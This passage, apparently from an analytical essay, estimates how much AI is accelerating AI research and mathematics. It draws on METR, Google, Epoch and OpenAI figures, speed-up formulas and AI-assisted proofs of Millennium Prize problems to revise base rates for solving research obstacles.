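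METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. These disclosures make the report more credible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

If obstacles fell faster in the same proportion, the constant rate from the 14 cases would change like this:

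| Pace of research | Half-life of an obstacle | Chance of a solution within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.2 years | 22% | 35% |
| 1.4 times | 5.8 years | 30% | 45% |
| 1.9 times | 4.3 years | 38% | 55% |
| 3 times | 2.7 years | 53% | 72% |

If obstacles are now solved 1.9 times as fast as before, the chance of solving all four of Karpathy's problems within ten years rises from 11% to 41%. Nearly doubling the pace changes a forecast that depends on several obstacles more than a forecast for just one.

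The conversion could err in either direction. METR compared the last year with 2024 and 2025, whereas the table's rate averages over cases going back to 1989. Obstacles named since 2020 were already being solved much faster than older ones, so the rate just before AI began to help may have been higher than the first row suggests. But METR measured "well-specified tasks", and scores on many of these were close to the maximum. A model can gain points on them for a year without getting closer to learning on the job.

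### Less sign of it elsewhere

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report from October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's own AI research and development. AI had taken over some parts of the work and wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

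Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index in October, and that Google was the closest it had been to the leaders since February. By its own account, Google caught up with a company that was moving twice as fast as before, without much acceleration from AI. Following others is easier than leading, so this doesn't refute METR, but it does suggest that compute and good researchers can still make up for having much less automation.

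A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different explanation. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he credited the company's faster progress to AI's growing role in building its successors. The work may have changed in those weeks, or the October team may have applied a stricter standard than an executive does in a newspaper interview. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

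Epoch AI tested models on work closer to a researcher's whole job. For the October round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the next round, which included newer versions of both. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. METR's figure of 1.9 is based on a version of that index, so this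 discrepancy is a good reason to be cautious about what the index measures.

Epoch's staff mostly analyse AI rather than train it, so their test is an imperfect guide to work inside Anthropic. A model can also speed up researchers without replacing them. If two-thirds of its work is good enough, it can save a lot of time as long as someone competent corrects the rest.

### The work that doesn't speed up

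Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of it spent writing code and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. With instant coding it would still take 50 days. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work s times,

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

and the result can never exceed 1/(1 − p). To be five times as fast, a laboratory has to speed up at least 80% of what it does. The formula also works backwards. If AI alone made Anthropic 1.9 times as fast, it must have sped up at least 47% of the work, even if it did that part in no time at all. Thomas Kwa made a similar argument on the forum LessWrong about the amount of code that engineers produce, though Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

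OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that help in guessing p. It estimates that OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. If research consisted entirely of the shorter tasks, and agents did their 46% instantly, the work would go about 1.9 times as fast. The agents completed 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to users.

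OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. By that estimate, 60% of a team with agents would do as well as the whole team without them, so the agents are worth about as much as having 1.7 times the staff.

Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains, of about 12 times, and Cotra explains why such a figure could be consistent with a mere doubling of progress. Progress in AI comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only the methods have sped up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, in the sense that

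pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

Tripling the pace takes nine times the labour if compute for experiments stays the same. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because the easy ideas have already been found.

Cotra's formula gives a speedup of about 3.2 for ten times the labour. This is more hopeful than the 100-day example, where speeding up half the work tenfold gave a factor of only 1.8, because the experiments in that example take 50 days whatever anyone does. Cotra's formula allows for researchers using extra thinking time to choose better experiments and so learn more from the same chips.

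Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for the work that removes obstacles. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in chips, data or ideas that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it learned more. If the acceleration compounds, a fixed multiplier is too low. Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, AI would have to take over more of the work that people still do. METR reports that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

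### Two Millennium problems in one year

Mathematics is the one field where AI has already broken a measured base rate. The conjectures that AI Impacts collected had a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance of a solution per problem per year. At the start of 2026, six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were still open. The chance that at least one of them would fall during the year was about 3.5%, and for two the calculation is

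15 × 0.0059² × 0.9941⁴ ≈ 0.0005

(There are 15 ways to choose two problems from six.) The probability is 0.05%, or about one chance in 2,000. Even at Hisano and Sornette's faster rate of 1% a year, it would be 0.14%.

Patel recounts that in the autumn AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, followed in November and was also produced with AI. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions the announcement of a proof obtained via Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lindy's law would have given the hypothesis about a 0.6% chance of being proved in 2026, no better than the constant rate.

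The list of problems had been fixed since 2000, so this result was not picked out by searching for coincidences after the event. It should also change the mind of a forecaster who had been almost sure of the old rate. Suppose that in January the forecaster gave a 95% chance to the old rate and a 5% chance to AI having raised it to 20% a year. Two solutions out of six have about a 25% chance at the higher rate and a much smaller chance at the old one, so by December the forecaster should be 96% confident in the higher rate.

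Nobody could have predicted the change from the old rate. It had closely fitted centuries of conjectures, and anyone relying on it would have been right about these six problems every year until 2026. Patel's summary of what models could do would have been more useful. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won olympiad gold, and early in 2026 they began to solve open problems that few people had tried. The trend in AI's mathematical abilities showed that the process behind the base rate was changing before the count of solved conjectures showed it.

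### From proofs to training runs

Patel expects the same thing to happen in AI research, and thinks it could matter more there. Mathematicians want understanding, so a machine that settles conjectures gives them only part of what they want. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. AI companies, however, will use a change that makes training more efficient even if nobody can explain why it works. Patel also thinks much of the progress in deep learning came from persistence and from combining existing ideas, which is what AI did so well in mathematics.

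Cindy Wu objected that somebody first has to turn a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied in November that AI research already has good measures, such as the loss on unseen text and how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also pointed out that methods invented for one purpose often turn out to be general. Researchers built the transformer for translation and first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs.

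Patel's reply works better for some obstacles than for others. Unstable training has an obvious measure, because anyone can see a spike in the loss. Learning on the job has nothing as clear. A benchmark can test whether a model remembers a fact from last week, but an employer wants to know whether it has become better at the job after six months, and that takes six months to find out. (A simulated job would be quicker, provided it resembled the real one.)

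Checking a proof in Lean also takes far less time and computing than checking an idea about large models. Suppose removing an obstacle takes ten rounds, each with a month of thinking and programming followed by a two-month training run. The total is 30 months. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times faster, the total is still 21 months, because the training runs take 20. If AI also chooses its experiments well enough to need only four rounds, the total falls to about eight months. For obstacles of this kind, good judgement about what to try next could save more time than faster work, and the models in Epoch's test were weak at this judgement.

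Many ideas can be tested without a large training run. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering and from synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without experts from other fields. The study used at most about $100,000 of computing time. If much of the remaining progress is like this, an AI company could run thousands of such tests at once. Researchers would still have to wait for the largest runs to work on obstacles that appear only in the largest models, such as some forms of instability.

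Robust accuracy on altered images would be a good place to check whether AI can shorten the time obstacles take to solve. Testing a new defence takes few resources, and the record score rose only slowly after 2020. If AI can speed up progress on any obstacle where solutions take few resources to test, that record should soon start rising much faster.
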